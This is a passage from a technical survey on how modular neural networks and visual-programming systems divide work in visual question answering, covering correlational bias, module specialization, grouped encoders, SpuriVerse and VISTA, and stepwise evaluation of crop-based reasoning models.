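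In their discussion, Jarvis and colleagues give a weaker condition, which is that the only consistent correlation a module encounters should be the one it is meant to learn. `find[A]` meets this condition, but `find[cube]` in CLEVR-CoGenT does not, because colour predicts shape. The SQOOP networks with learned word weights are also consistent with this, as their error fell sharply when the word X was paired with two values of Y instead of one and so predicted Y less reliably.

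SQOOP is also a more lenient test, because `find[A]` could depend slightly on B without changing the tree's answers.

### When training also assigns the work

In all these networks, the designer decided which module does which part of the task. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie left this decision to training in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* Each example comes with a label $c$ for one of $R$ rules. In the simplest version, the rule determines how to combine two inputs:

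$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

The network averages the outputs of its $R$ modules, using weights that should assign each rule to a single module. The researchers compared four designs: one large network without modules, modules whose weights depend on the whole input, modules whose weights depend only on the rule label, and modules with the correct weights supplied. They trained about 20,000 networks with 2 to 32 rules.

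Two of their five measures show why they needed more than one. Let $p(m)$ be the average weight of module $m$, and $p(m,r)$ the joint probability of module $m$ and rule $r$. Then

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

$$\text{lack of specialization} = 1 - \frac{1}{\log R}\sum_{m,r} p(m,r)\log\frac{p(m,r)}{p(m)\,p(r)}$$

Both measures range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). If every module takes an equal share of every rule, collapse is 0 because no module is idle, but lack of specialization is 1. Suppose there are two equally common rules and two modules, and module 1 gets 90% of the weight on the first rule and 30% on the second. Module 1's average weight is 60% and module 2's is 40%, so collapse is only 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, but lack of specialization is 0.70.

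The remaining measures are a second version of collapse, the distance from a perfect one-to-one assignment, and how closely module use follows changes in each rule's frequency.

Learned weights produced more specialization than random weights but far less than the correct assignment. Both collapse and specialization got worse with more rules. Giving the weighting mechanism only the rule label as input helped slightly. Networks with the correct assignment usually had the lowest error, especially with many rules. Modules with learned weights did only slightly better than the single large network.

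The data in these experiments had no correlational bias. The rules were equally common and independent of the inputs, and the supply of new examples was unlimited. So gradient descent often fails to divide the work properly even under good conditions. But these measures record only which module is active, so they can't detect a module that handles the right rule using the wrong information.

Many large language models now learn such assignments using a design called a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few of many subnetworks. The gap that Mittal and colleagues found remains. In *MoE Routing Testbed* (2026), a router built from the known subject areas of the text outperformed every learned router. *RouterInterp* (2026) examines, for each expert in two language models, the 20 features that best predict when it is active, and finds that they fall into about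 11 unrelated groups. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) offers the explanation that the router sends inputs with similar internal representations to similar experts, and these similarities need not match any division a person would make.

Modules specialize more easily when the data has clear categories. *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025) proves that, when the data consists of distinct clusters, gradient descent can train a router to send each cluster to suitable experts. In the image classifiers of *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (2026), most experts came to handle one or two classes. Adding a penalty to the training objective can also help. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026), ordinary training spread each task over many experts. Training with the penalty sent each task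 mostly to one expert with about the same accuracy, but it requires knowing the tasks in advance.

### Noise that favours separate modules

Qian, Liang and Fiete found a way to encourage a network to separate into parts without specifying them in advance. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, they trained a fully connected network to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. With ordinary training, the network mixed the inputs in its hidden layers and separated them again at the end. Adding constant noise to the neurons didn't change this, but when the noise grew with a neuron's activity, the network divided into four separate parts.

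Constant noise acts like a penalty on the squared weights, and mixing the inputs doesn't increase that penalty. Noise that grows with activity acts more like the penalty

$$L = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} \left(W_{\ell,ij}\right)^2 \left(h_{\ell,j}\right)^2$$

where $h_{\ell,j}$ is the activity of neuron $j$ in layer $\ell$ and $W_{\ell,ij}$ is its weight to neuron $i$ in the next layer. A neuron that responds to a single input is less active overall, so separate parts reduce the penalty. Training with this formula instead of noise also produced four parts.

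A linear network trained with activity-dependent noise did not divide into modules, which is a reason not to apply the linear theory too literally. A nonlinear network can learn a separation that the designer didn't build in if something in training rewards it.

But learning the separation takes a lot of data. For $D$ functions, the researchers estimate that the number of examples needed is roughly

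$$N^* \sim \beta D\left(\frac{L}{\Delta x}\right)^D$$

Here $L$ is the width of the input range, $\Delta x$ is the distance over which the functions are nearly straight, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $L/\Delta x$ is 10, going from two functions to four multiplies the requirement by 200. The experiments showed the same exponential growth. Their inputs were independent, so they don't show whether the penalty would separate shape from colour when the two are correlated.

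Building the modules in from the start avoids this drawback, but the modules still need enough capacity. When they were only one layer deep, the fully connected layers after them performed part of their sub-tasks. This mostly stopped when the modules were at least two layers deep, even if the fully connected part was deeper than the modules. If a module is too simple for its sub-task, the next step may therefore perform part of it.

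Even complete separation of the inputs doesn't guarantee the intended function. The experiment on part of a function's domain, described earlier, used

$$f(x_1, x_2) = e^{-2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)}$$

In training, $x_1$ and $x_2$ always had the same sign, which is a correlational bias, and the test used opposite signs. Each module received one input and should have learned to square it. In most runs the modules did, but in two or three out of 20 they learned another solution. In its simplest form, each module returns the square with the sign of its input, and the next layer ignores the sign of the sum. For inputs of 0.6 and 0.6, the sum is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is correct. For 0.6 and −0.6, the sum is 0.36 − 0.36 = 0, and the network returns 1 instead of 0.24.

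## How finely to divide the work, and what each module should see

The designer of a module network has to decide which sub-tasks share weights. "Green" and "red" can share weights, as can "green" and "cube", or each can have its own. This affects what each module learns because shared weights adapt to every sub-task that uses them. D'Amario and colleagues compared the options on biased data in 2021 and found that dividing the image encoder, which most designs leave whole, helped most.

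### Three stages, three degrees of division

A module network can be divided into three stages: the image encoder, the intermediate modules (such as `find` and `filter`) and the classifier that produces the answer. At each stage, one set of weights can serve all sub-tasks, a group of related sub-tasks such as the colours, or a single sub-task such as "green".

For the intermediate modules, Find is the shared extreme and Residual gives every sub-task its own weights. D'Amario and colleagues added a version in between, with one Find module per group:

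$$u = \text{ReLU}(W_1^g * s + b_1^g)$$

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_2^g * (\gamma_k \odot u) + b_2^g\big)$$

Here $g$ is the group that contains sub-task $k$. "Green" and "red" share filters and differ only in the embedding $\gamma_k$. "7" uses the filters of the digit group.

Dividing the image encoder works the same way. `find[green]` receives features from a colour encoder, and `find[7]` from a digit encoder. Both encoders receive the whole image, but only colour sub-tasks train the colour encoder. The program stays the same however the designer divides the weights.

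### Digits with 21 attribute values

To test these designs, D'Amario and colleagues built VQA-MNIST, a family of four datasets of handwritten digits. Each object is one of ten digits in one of five colours, three sizes and three levels of brightness. That makes 21 attribute values and 10 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 450 combinations. All questions have yes-or-no answers, in equal numbers, and belong to one of four tasks:

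- recognizing an attribute of a single object ("Is it green?")
- recognizing an attribute when the image also contains a second object
- comparing an attribute of two objects in separate images
- comparing the positions of two objects in one image

The bias is set by $r$, the minimum number of times each attribute value must appear in the training combinations, which ranges from 1 to 20. With $r = 1$, sampling selects between 10 and 18 combinations, at most 4% of the total. With $r = 20$, it selects at least 200. Every training set has 210,000 examples and every test uses the same held-out combinations, so only the variety of the training data changes.

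With $r = 1$, a digit may occur in just one colour. If all 3s and 7s are green and no other digits are, a module can answer "Is it green?" by recognizing 3s and 7s.

All the designs scored close to 100% on new images of familiar combinations but did much worse on held-out combinations, especially when training included few combinations.

D'Amario and colleagues then repeated two of the tasks with ten times as many examples of the same combinations. Accuracy on held-out combinations did not improve. They ran each design only once at this size and stopped some runs early, though by then the loss had levelled off.

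*Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (del Río, Florea and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a transformer trained on CLEVR-like scenes that left out some combinations of colour and shape. With eight colours, accuracy at naming the shapes of cubes and cylinders was 99 points lower on held-out combinations than on familiar ones, which left it far below chance. More training images of the same kind lowered held-out accuracy slightly further, but increasing the number of colours to 216 raised it by up to 89 points. A quarter of the images with 216 colours worked much better than the full set with eight. Part of the gain from more colours may come from an easier test, because with 216 colours a shade held out for cubes can closely resemble one that cubes had in training.

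### Which designs did best

The table compares the five main designs on held-out combinations in VQA-MNIST.

| Image encoder | Intermediate modules | Classifier | Held-out combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Shared | Shared | Worst |
| Shared | Per group | Per group | Clearly below grouped encoder with the rest shared |
| Per group | Shared | Shared | Among the best two |
| Per group | Per group | Per group | Among the best two |
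| Per sub-task | Per sub-task | Per sub-task | Clearly below the best two |

Some designs differed by about 15 points. Grouping the encoder alone worked better than grouping both later stages, and dividing only the classifier did not help.

Further comparisons rule out some explanations for the poor results with one module per sub-task. Replacing the Residual modules with separate Find modules made little difference, so the architecture of the intermediate modules does not explain the results. The grouped encoders still did best with ten times as much data, so a shortage of examples does not explain them either. Giving each sub-task its own encoder while sharing everything else was better than sharing everything, but worse than grouping the encoders.

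All of these results are answer accuracies. In the tasks that ask about one attribute, the program has a single step, so the accuracy comes close to measuring whether the network performs that sub-task, but it doesn't show how much the encoder, the module and the classifier each contribute. In the comparison tasks, two wrong steps can also produce a right answer, as in the networks that swapped cubes and cylinders.

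### Why groups might work best

The experiments show that grouped encoders help, but they don't establish why. D'Amario and colleagues point to earlier work on object recognition, in which networks generalized better when individual neurons were invariant, meaning they responded the same way when an irrelevant attribute changed. D'Amario and colleagues did not measure invariance in their own networks.

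Evidence from another task makes this explanation less certain. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) trained image classifiers on seven single corruptions and tested them on combinations of those corruptions. Modular networks tended to do better than networks without modules, but the degree of invariance did not correlate with accuracy on the combinations.

Another possible explanation is that grouping balances two effects. An encoder that serves only "green" can learn to recognize 3s and 7s instead of the colour, if those are the only green digits. To use the same shortcut, an encoder for all five colours would have to learn which digits go with each colour, while recognizing colour works for all five. Sharing weights within the group therefore favours learning to recognize colour. But if the encoder also serves questions about digits, it must learn to recognize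 digits, and the colour modules can then use those features as a shortcut. One could test this by checking how easily a classifier can identify the digit from the colour encoder's features.

Grouping still does not achieve the exact separation that Jarvis and colleagues found necessary in linear networks, because the colour encoder receives the pixels that show the digit.

In 2025, Béna and Goodman tested more directly what each module should receive, using tasks with two digits. Modules specialized more when each received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most, and the modules specialized once they were too small to recognize both. Specialization fell as the two digits became more correlated, even when each module received only its own digit.

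Making encoders smaller, as this might suggest, can reduce accuracy. When del Río and colleagues narrowed their transformer, its accuracy fell on both familiar and held-out combinations.

### Grouped encoders on CLEVR-CoGenT

D'Amario and colleagues next applied the idea to Vector-NMN on CLEVR-CoGenT, where shape and colour are correlated. They used eight groups: counting, colours, materials, shapes, sizes, spatial relations, logical operations and the input scene. Each group had its own two convolutional layers, but all started from the same pretrained ResNet-101 features.

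Accuracy on held-out combinations rose from 73.2% to 77.3%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 98.0% to 94.4%. The next table gives held-out accuracy for several types of question. It includes results for a network with a shared encoder and batch normalization, which rescales activity inside the network during training.

| Question | Shared encoder | Shared, with batch normalization | Grouped encoders |
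|---|---|---|---|
| Name a shape | 40% | 41% | 52% |
| Compare two shapes | 89% | 86% | 79% |
| Name a colour | 60% | 66% | 67% |
| Compare two colours | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Compare two sizes | 75% | 78% | 88% |
| Compare two materials | 74% | 77% | 84% |
| Count objects | 70% | 72% | 71% |

The fall in shape comparisons fits the earlier suggestion that the network now swaps only some cubes and cylinders. Suppose it always recognizes spheres, names each cube or cylinder correctly with probability $p$, and otherwise swaps the two names. If questions ask about all three shapes equally often, the accuracy at naming them is

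$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3}\,p$$

An accuracy of 40% then means that $p = 0.10$, and 52% means that $p = 0.28$. If half of the comparisons involve a sphere and mistakes on different objects are independent, the accuracy at comparing shapes is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right)$$

This gives 91% for $p = 0.10$ and 80% for $p = 0.28$, close to the measured 89% and 79%. By the same estimate, the network still misnames about 72% of cubes and cylinders, so the grouped encoders reduced the dependence on colour but did not come close to removing it.

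The other results are harder to interpret. Batch normalization alone improved colour naming almost as much as the grouped encoders did, although its result varied considerably between runs. Comparisons of size and material improved by 10 points or more, which could mean the network found the right objects more often. But counting, which also requires finding the right objects, hardly changed.

### Only two objects per image

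In the original SQOOP images, a letter appears alongside many others even when the questions always pair it with the same letter. In D'Amario and colleagues' two-object version, each object appears with only one other object during training, in both the questions and the images.

| Network | Five objects | Two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Tree of Find modules | 99.8% | 84% |
| Tree of Residual modules | 99.96% | 88.5% |
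| MAC | 84% | 66% |
| FiLM | 70% | 77% |

The extra objects seem to have helped the trees learn their sub-tasks. With five objects, `find[D]` has to distinguish D from many other letters. If D appears only with G, the module can instead select whatever isn't G, and this rule fails when D appears with A. D'Amario and colleagues did not inspect the modules' outputs, so this shortcut is only one possible cause of the errors.

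They consider the advantage of Residual modules consistent with their other findings. This advantage shows that dividing the intermediate modules can help, but both trees used a shared image encoder and neither divided the modules by group. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether grouped encoders would help when objects are correlated.

### Biased programs

In a pilot experiment, D'Amario and colleagues trained the Vector-NMN with grouped encoders on ordinary CLEVR and tested it on CLOSURE, so the bias was in the programs rather than in the colours of the shapes.

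The grouped encoders did worse on all seven question types, and the average fell from 94.4% to 80.6%. The three types that join descriptions with "and" or "or" lost between 20 and 23 points, and the other four lost between 5 and 10.

D'Amario and colleagues suggest that more modules create more possible networks, so the test networks can differ more from the training networks. Separate encoders may also give the modules fewer features in common, which could make each module depend more on the modules that usually precede it. Neither explanation has direct evidence yet. Still, the result means that a division that helps with correlated attributes can hurt when the programs are biased.

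### Modules made of transformers

*Transformer Module Networks for Systematic Generalization in Visual Question Answering* examined the division of work in a newer architecture. The network represents the image as a list of vectors, called tokens, and each module is a small stack of transformer layers that updates all of them. To answer "How many yellow spheres are there?", the network applies `filter[sphere]`, then `filter[yellow]`, then `count`. An additional token collects information along the way, and a classifier uses that token to produce the answer.

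Dividing the work into modules made little difference on CLEVR-CoGenT, as described earlier. On CLOSURE, however, the modules scored 90.9% when arranged in a chain and 95.4% when arranged in a tree, while an ordinary transformer that also received the program scored 64.5%.

To find out which kind of division mattered, the researchers assigned sub-tasks to the modules of the chain in four ways:

| How the program selects a module | Modules | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
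|---|---|---|---|
| One module per sub-task | 26 | 98.0% | 90.9% |
| One per group of similar sub-tasks | 12 | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| One per random group | 12 | 97.9% | 93.0% |
| By position in the program | 12 | 92.2% | 68.4% |

Random groups of sub-tasks worked almost as well as meaningful ones. In one random group, the same module filtered objects by shape, found the intersection of two sets and checked that a set contained exactly one object. It mattered that a given sub-task always used the same module, but the sub-tasks sharing a module didn't need to be similar.

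This does not contradict the VQA-MNIST results, because ordinary CLEVR has no correlation between shape and colour that meaningful groups could counteract. It fits the pilot experiment with biased programs, where a coarser division also worked better on new programs.

The researchers concluded from example attention maps that the modules had learned their functions properly. In one example, `filter[yellow]` ran after `filter[sphere]` and should have attended only to yellow spheres, but it also attended to a yellow cube. The network might still combine the two conditions in its tokens, which an attention map would not show. The published examples come from CLEVR and CLOSURE, so they don't show what the modules do with held-out combinations of shape and colour.

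### Modules that compare objects with prototypes

Another approach changes the features that the modules receive. In *Divide and Conquer*, Chen and Zhao (2023) built POEM, a module network for real photographs that describes each region of an image by its similarity to 1,000 prototypes. A network learns these prototypes while it is trained to list the objects in an image, whereas Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes are averages of labelled examples. POEM's prototypes can represent round shapes, stripes, wheels or text.

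For region $i$ with visual features $V_i$, the network computes

$$S_i = \tanh(V_i P)$$

$P$ contains the prototypes, so $S_i$ is a list of 1,000 similarity scores. A module such as `find` uses these scores and information from the question to decide which regions to attend to. Even if no training image contained a honey jar, the module can use the jar's similarity to prototypes for round things and containers.

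Chen and Zhao added the prototypes to a version of Shi and colleagues' XNM network. They tested the modified network on objects absent from training and on two datasets used to check whether a network relies on common answers. In VQA-CP, how often each answer occurs for a given question type differs between training and testing. GQA-OOD is used to compare accuracy on common and rare answers.

| Test | XNM | With prototypes |
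|---|---|---|
| New objects, VQA | 52.8% | 54.8% |
| New objects, GQA | 57.5% | 59.7% |
| VQA-CP | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| GQA-OOD, rare answers | 46.1% | 46.9% |

The gains are modest, and they depend on how the network learns the prototypes. When it learned them from question answering alone, its accuracy on VQA-CP was 50.4%, lower than that of XNM without prototypes.

None of these tests holds out combinations of attributes, and the prototypes may carry a correlational bias into the modules. When Chen and Zhao grouped objects by their similarity to the prototypes, one group contained umpires, bleachers, stadiums and baseballs, which look very different but often appear together. Chen and Zhao present this as a useful connection between related objects, but it could also lead `find[baseball]` to select an umpire. They give only examples of what the modules attend to, so it is unclear how often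 this happens.

### Choosing the division automatically

D'Amario and colleagues chose their groups by hand and named automatic grouping as a goal for future work. In recent designs, training determines more of how the work is divided, but the resulting modules don't have named sub-tasks.

In SyncNet, which Willems and colleagues tested on SQOOP in 2026, the modules divide up the image instead of the steps of a program. Each module learns a preference for certain locations. Removing these preferences lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from 72.9% to 50.0%, which is chance, and no run learned to generalize. Sharing the same recurrent weights across all modules lowered accuracy only to 67.0%, and some of that drop may come from having fewer weights. For SyncNet, dividing the input mattered more than giving each module its own recurrent weights.

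*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* makes modules compete for inputs and lets training adjust how many neurons each one has. With 4, 8 or 16 modules, the network sorted 100 classes of photographs into coarser or finer groups without losing accuracy. These groups contain whole objects, but a module network must also separate the attributes of a single object, such as a cube's colour and shape. The researchers tested single layers in a controlled setting and do not claim to have found complete chains of modules that perform a computation together.

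## Modules built from pretrained vision and language models

Most of the module networks described so far learned their modules from the same kind of questions they answer. Since 2022, researchers have also built modular systems from pretrained vision and language models. A program or a language model calls these models one after another without changing their weights. A module with fixed weights can't adapt to the other modules, but it keeps whatever correlations it learned from its own training data.

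### Programs that call pretrained models

*Visual Programming* (2022) introduced VisProg, in which a language model writes a short program and an interpreter runs it line by line. For questions about photographs, the program can call a model that locates objects, a model that answers questions about a region, and simple functions for cropping and counting. The interpreter stores and displays the result of every line, so a person can inspect it.

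ViperGPT, from 2023, uses Python programs instead. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, illustrate it with a question about black cats. For "How many dogs are black?", the program would look roughly like this:

`dogs = image.find("dog")`

`black = [d for d in dogs if d.verify_property("dog", "black")]`

`return len(black)`

Here `find` calls an object detector, `verify_property` calls a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and `len` is Python's built-in function that counts the items in a list.

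Ke and colleagues place both systems in the second of five stages of recent work. In the first stage, a language model splits a question into simpler ones for a vision-language model to answer. In the second, the language model calls a wider range of tools, often through a program. In the third, the model that plans the steps can also take the image as input. The last two stages mostly replace separate modules with a single vision-language model that writes out its reasoning or examines the image repeatedly, for example by zooming in on different regions.

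### What changes when a module is frozen

In the program above, the detector receives no training signal from the count, so it can't learn to return only black dogs on the new task, as `find[dogs]` could when it was trained together with `filter[black]`. Its only text input is the word "dog", so the word vectors can't carry information from the rest of the question. `len`, like Sum-count, can't correct the detector's mistakes.

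The detector may still be biased. If most dogs in its original training photographs were outdoors, it might miss a dog on a sofa. Researchers usually can't check for such correlations because the training data is too large to annotate and often isn't public.

Freezing the modules also doesn't force the system to use them as intended. ViperGPT's modules include BLIP-2, a vision-language model that can answer many questions by itself. A program can pass it the whole question, much as the text network of Subramanian and colleagues could skip its other modules by using `extract-answer`.

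Khandelwal and colleagues tested how much ViperGPT's modules other than BLIP-2 contribute. The original ViperGPT used a different selection of modules for each task and beat BLIP-2 by an average of 8.7 points on two benchmarks. With the same modules for every task, it scored 0.8 points lower than BLIP-2. Removing every module except BLIP-2 left ViperGPT with about 95% of its performance on open-ended questions and 122% on multiple-choice ones.

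The effect of removing BLIP-2 from ViperGPT depended on how answers were scored. When a language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, ViperGPT kept 84% of its performance on open-ended questions, even though it had no other module that could describe an image in words. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that the other modules compensated. By the benchmarks' own scoring rules, however, ViperGPT kept less than half of its performance. On OK-VQA, a dataset of questions that require outside knowledge, its score fell from 57.1% to 49.6% according to the language model and from 37.2% to 7.7% by the benchmark's rule.

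Some of the answers that the judge accepted may have been guesses. ViperGPT can query a language model that doesn't see the image, and the language model that writes its programs can put an answer directly into the code. Either model can produce a plausible answer from the wording of the question alone.

### Wrong programs and wrong perceptions

When a visual program fails, either the program or one of its modules may be at fault. *VDebugger* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) attributed 58% of errors to the logic of the program in a preliminary analysis. By contrast, *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) inspected VisProg on 100 examples from each of three datasets and found very few wrong programs; most errors came from the vision models. Better program-writing models may explain part of the difference, but the two analyses used different set-ups.

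In one example from the 2025 analysis, the question is whether an image contains a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program correctly located both objects and queried a vision model about each. The laptop was plastic, but the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69, which made the final answer wrong. If the chair had been plastic too, the final answer would have been right despite this mistake, because only one of the two objects has to be plastic.

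Optimizing the vision models for the task then reduced vision errors by 7 points on NLVR2 and 24 points on Open Images. Modules tuned this way are no longer frozen, so they could again start to perform one another's sub-tasks if they are trained only on final answers.

### SpuriVerse

Testing a pretrained model for correlational bias is difficult without control over its training data. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had answered incorrectly, and looked for errors that a misleading feature could explain. For example, a model may answer that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the sun is shining.

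GPT-4o proposed 1,717 such cases, and human annotators accepted 194 of them. For each accepted case, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without. They kept the question if the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, has 124 questions, each with one original photograph and ten generated images that contain the feature.

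All 15 models tested scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing on the original photographs. These scores overstate the models' weakness, because GPT-4o had already got every photograph wrong. Comparing images with and without the feature gives better evidence that the feature matters, although the two sets come from separate scene descriptions and may differ in other ways.

### How VISTA restricts what each model sees

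*Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents VISTA, a system designed to make misleading features harder to use. Its "sensor" is a frozen vision-language model that answers short questions about the image. Its "reasoner" is a language model that never sees the image. The reasoner receives the original question and its answer options, asks the sensor up to 24 questions, and combines the replies into an answer.

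The sensor sees only the image and the current query, not the original question, the options or the earlier conversation. It may answer queries about:

- whether something is present
- basic properties such as colour
- spatial relations
- simple activities
- written text and symbols
- the number of objects

It can also give a short overview of the scene. It should refuse any query that requires outside knowledge or several steps of inference.

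In one example, the question is whether some men are assembling parts of a building. On its own, the sensor's underlying model answered yes because of the scaffolding and the men's clothes. VISTA's reasoner generated a question about what the men were doing and then correctly answered that they were not assembling anything.

Only a written prompt enforces these restrictions. Ye and colleagues compared 100 of the sensor's decisions to answer or refuse with human judgements and reported 86% agreement. The reasoner can still merge steps. For example, "How many black dogs are there?" combines finding, filtering and counting, but the sensor might accept it as a counting query.

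The paper gives a mathematical argument for the restricted interface as well. It bounds the expected difference between the loss on training examples, $\hat{L}$, and the loss on new examples from the same distribution, $L$:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\hat{L} - L]\right| \le \sqrt{2T \log |\Sigma_\perp|}$$

$T$ is the number of rounds and $|\Sigma_\perp|$ is the number of possible replies, including a refusal. Both losses lie between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 1. Even with one round and two possible replies, the bound is $\sqrt{2 \log 2} \approx 1.18$, which excludes no possible difference. The case for the interface therefore depends on the experiments.

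### Training on 641 questions

Ye and colleagues trained only the reasoner. They took questions from five datasets and used a large vision-language model to select those that needed at least two visual steps. They then gave the questions to three models without the images and discarded any question that at least one model answered correctly twice. This left 691 questions, 641 for training and 50 for validation. The filter makes guesses based on the wording less likely to be correct, though the reasoner still sees the answer options and can guess.

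During training, the reasoner attempts each question eight times. Attempt $j$ earns a reward $R_j$ of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then compares the attempts with one another:

$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

$\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight attempts' rewards, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If two of the eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a value of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failed ones less likely.

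Every word the reasoner wrote in an attempt gets the same value. A pointless query in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the query that determined the answer, so this is still end-task supervision. Unlike the modules in a jointly trained module network, however, the sensor can't change in response to this supervision.

### Results on SpuriVerse

The table gives accuracy on SpuriVerse and on SeedBench, a general benchmark that doesn't target misleading features. Each column names the vision-language model that answered alone or served as VISTA's sensor.

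| System | SpuriVerse, Qwen2.5-VL | SeedBench, Qwen2.5-VL | SpuriVerse, Llama 3.2 | SeedBench, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, direct answer | 37.5% | 75.3% | 39.8% | 73.3% |
| Model alone, step-by-step answer | 47.4% | 77.6% | 38.9% | 74.8% |
| Model alone, trained on example answers | 34.8% | 75.7% | 40.2% | 68.2% |
| Model alone, reinforcement learning | 44.5% | 78.0% | – | – |
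| VISTA, untrained reasoner | 46.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 66.2% |
| VISTA, trained reasoner | 53.8% | 76.4% | 46.5% | 75.2% |

The paper reports that VISTA gains 16.29 points with Qwen and 6.77 with Llama over a direct answer from the vision-language model without further training. Its gain over the best alternative for each model is 6.37 points in both cases. This is still good evidence that the design helps, especially because reinforcement learning on the same questions left Qwen slightly worse on SpuriVerse than answering step by step without training.

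The refusals account for only part of the gain. When Ye and colleagues let the sensor answer every query, accuracy with Qwen fell from 53.8% to 51.4% on SpuriVerse and rose from 76.4% to 77.3% on SeedBench. When they replaced the Qwen sensor with Gemma 3, which the reasoner had not been trained with, the trained reasoner scored 43.9% on SpuriVerse and the untrained one 37.7%, so most of what the reasoner had learned did not depend on a particular sensor.

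A much simpler method may work about as well. Yang and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL that the image might contain misleading features and asked it to describe them before answering. Its accuracy on the generated images rose from 41.8% to 56.9%. VISTA scored 56.4% with the answer options in their original order. The two papers used different procedures, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a restricted interface is not the only way to get an improvement of this size.

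More than 60% of the correct answers in SpuriVerse are option B, so Ye and colleagues shuffled the options for their main results. Shuffling lowered VISTA's score with the Llama sensor from 55.1% to 46.5%. The reasoner had probably been choosing B too readily when it was uncertain, and no restriction on the sensor could prevent that.

### What the human analysis examined

All the results in the table depend only on final answers. In three smaller analyses, including the check on refusals, people examined the intermediate steps.

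In another test, annotators read VISTA's reasoning on 30 SpuriVerse questions alongside step-by-step reasoning from a vision-language model. They judged 23 of VISTA's 30 traces (76.67%) to be free of the misleading feature, compared with 13 of 30 (43.33%) for the other model. The sample is small, and the test can miss a biased sensor. If the sensor outputs "it is raining" because the image contains an umbrella, the reasoner receives only the statement about rain. The written reasoning then appears free of the misleading feature, even though the umbrella determined the answer.

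The remaining analysis examined 100 wrong answers from VISTA on three benchmarks. Annotators attributed 56% of them to the sensor, 28% to the reasoner and 13% to other causes. Because the sample contains no correct answers, it doesn't show how often VISTA was right despite a false reply from the sensor.

In one example, the sensor repeatedly counted two sculptures as people. The reasoner queried what was in the image and how many sculptures there were, detected the contradiction, and gave the correct answer. Such recoveries make the system more reliable, but they also make its overall accuracy a poor measure of the sensor's accuracy. Similarly, Layer-count could return the right number when `find` had selected the wrong boxes.

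### Scoring the intermediate steps

Few benchmarks test the steps directly, which Ke and colleagues list as an important limitation of current evaluation. Even where reference results exist, researchers may not use them. Akter, Lee and colleagues (2024) generated a correct result for every step of the questions in *VISREAS* but scored only the final answers. Some of the questions mention an object or relation that the image doesn't contain, and the system should point this out. ViperGPT and VisProg never did. Final-answer scores can't show whether the systems' detectors reported objects that weren't there or their programs ignored an empty result.

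*Benchmarking Multimodal CoT Reward Model Stepwise by Visual Program* (2025) labels each block of a visual program automatically. A block counts as relevant if it runs without an error, and as logically correct if its output passes checks on format and basic logical operations. A separate cross-validation checks whether the attributes are correct. A detector that returned only black dogs could be labeled both relevant and logically correct, since its output would be a valid list of dogs.

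The most detailed measurements come from models that answer questions by cropping the image and examining the crops. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested several on V\*, a benchmark that requires finding a small object in a large photograph. An answer counted as having a relevant crop if GPT-4o judged that at least one crop showed something the question mentioned. This test is more lenient than comparing boxes with annotations, because a crop of almost the whole image could pass. Even so, only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's came with a relevant crop.

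Hou and colleagues then trained a model, CodeV, rewarding it for relevant crops as well as correct answers. They also blacked out every crop before the model saw it and recorded how often the final answer changed. The table gives all results as a share of the test questions.

| Model | Correct answers | Correct, with a relevant crop | Answer changes if crops are masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 2.1% |
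| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 5.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 9.6% |

DeepEyes and CodeV had the same accuracy, although CodeV cropped the relevant part of the image far more often. On HRBench-8K, which uses larger images, CodeV answered 71.3% of the questions correctly, but only 13.3% of the questions had both a correct answer and a relevant crop.

Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its crops, because masking them often changed its reasoning and its next action. But more than 90% of its final answers stayed the same. The model still has the original image and can answer from it without the crop.

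Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, have the model itself judge whether each crop helps with the question. The judgement goes back into the model's context, and it also determines part of the reward:

$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{fail}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}}$$

If one of a model's four tool calls fails and another returns an unhelpful crop, this part of the reward is 0.5. The next table shows the results of removing each of the two uses of the judgement. Accuracy is the average over three benchmarks. The last two columns cover only correct answers for which the model produced a crop, and give the share that had a helpful crop.

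| Use of the judgement | Accuracy | Helpful crop, V\* | Helpful crop, HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
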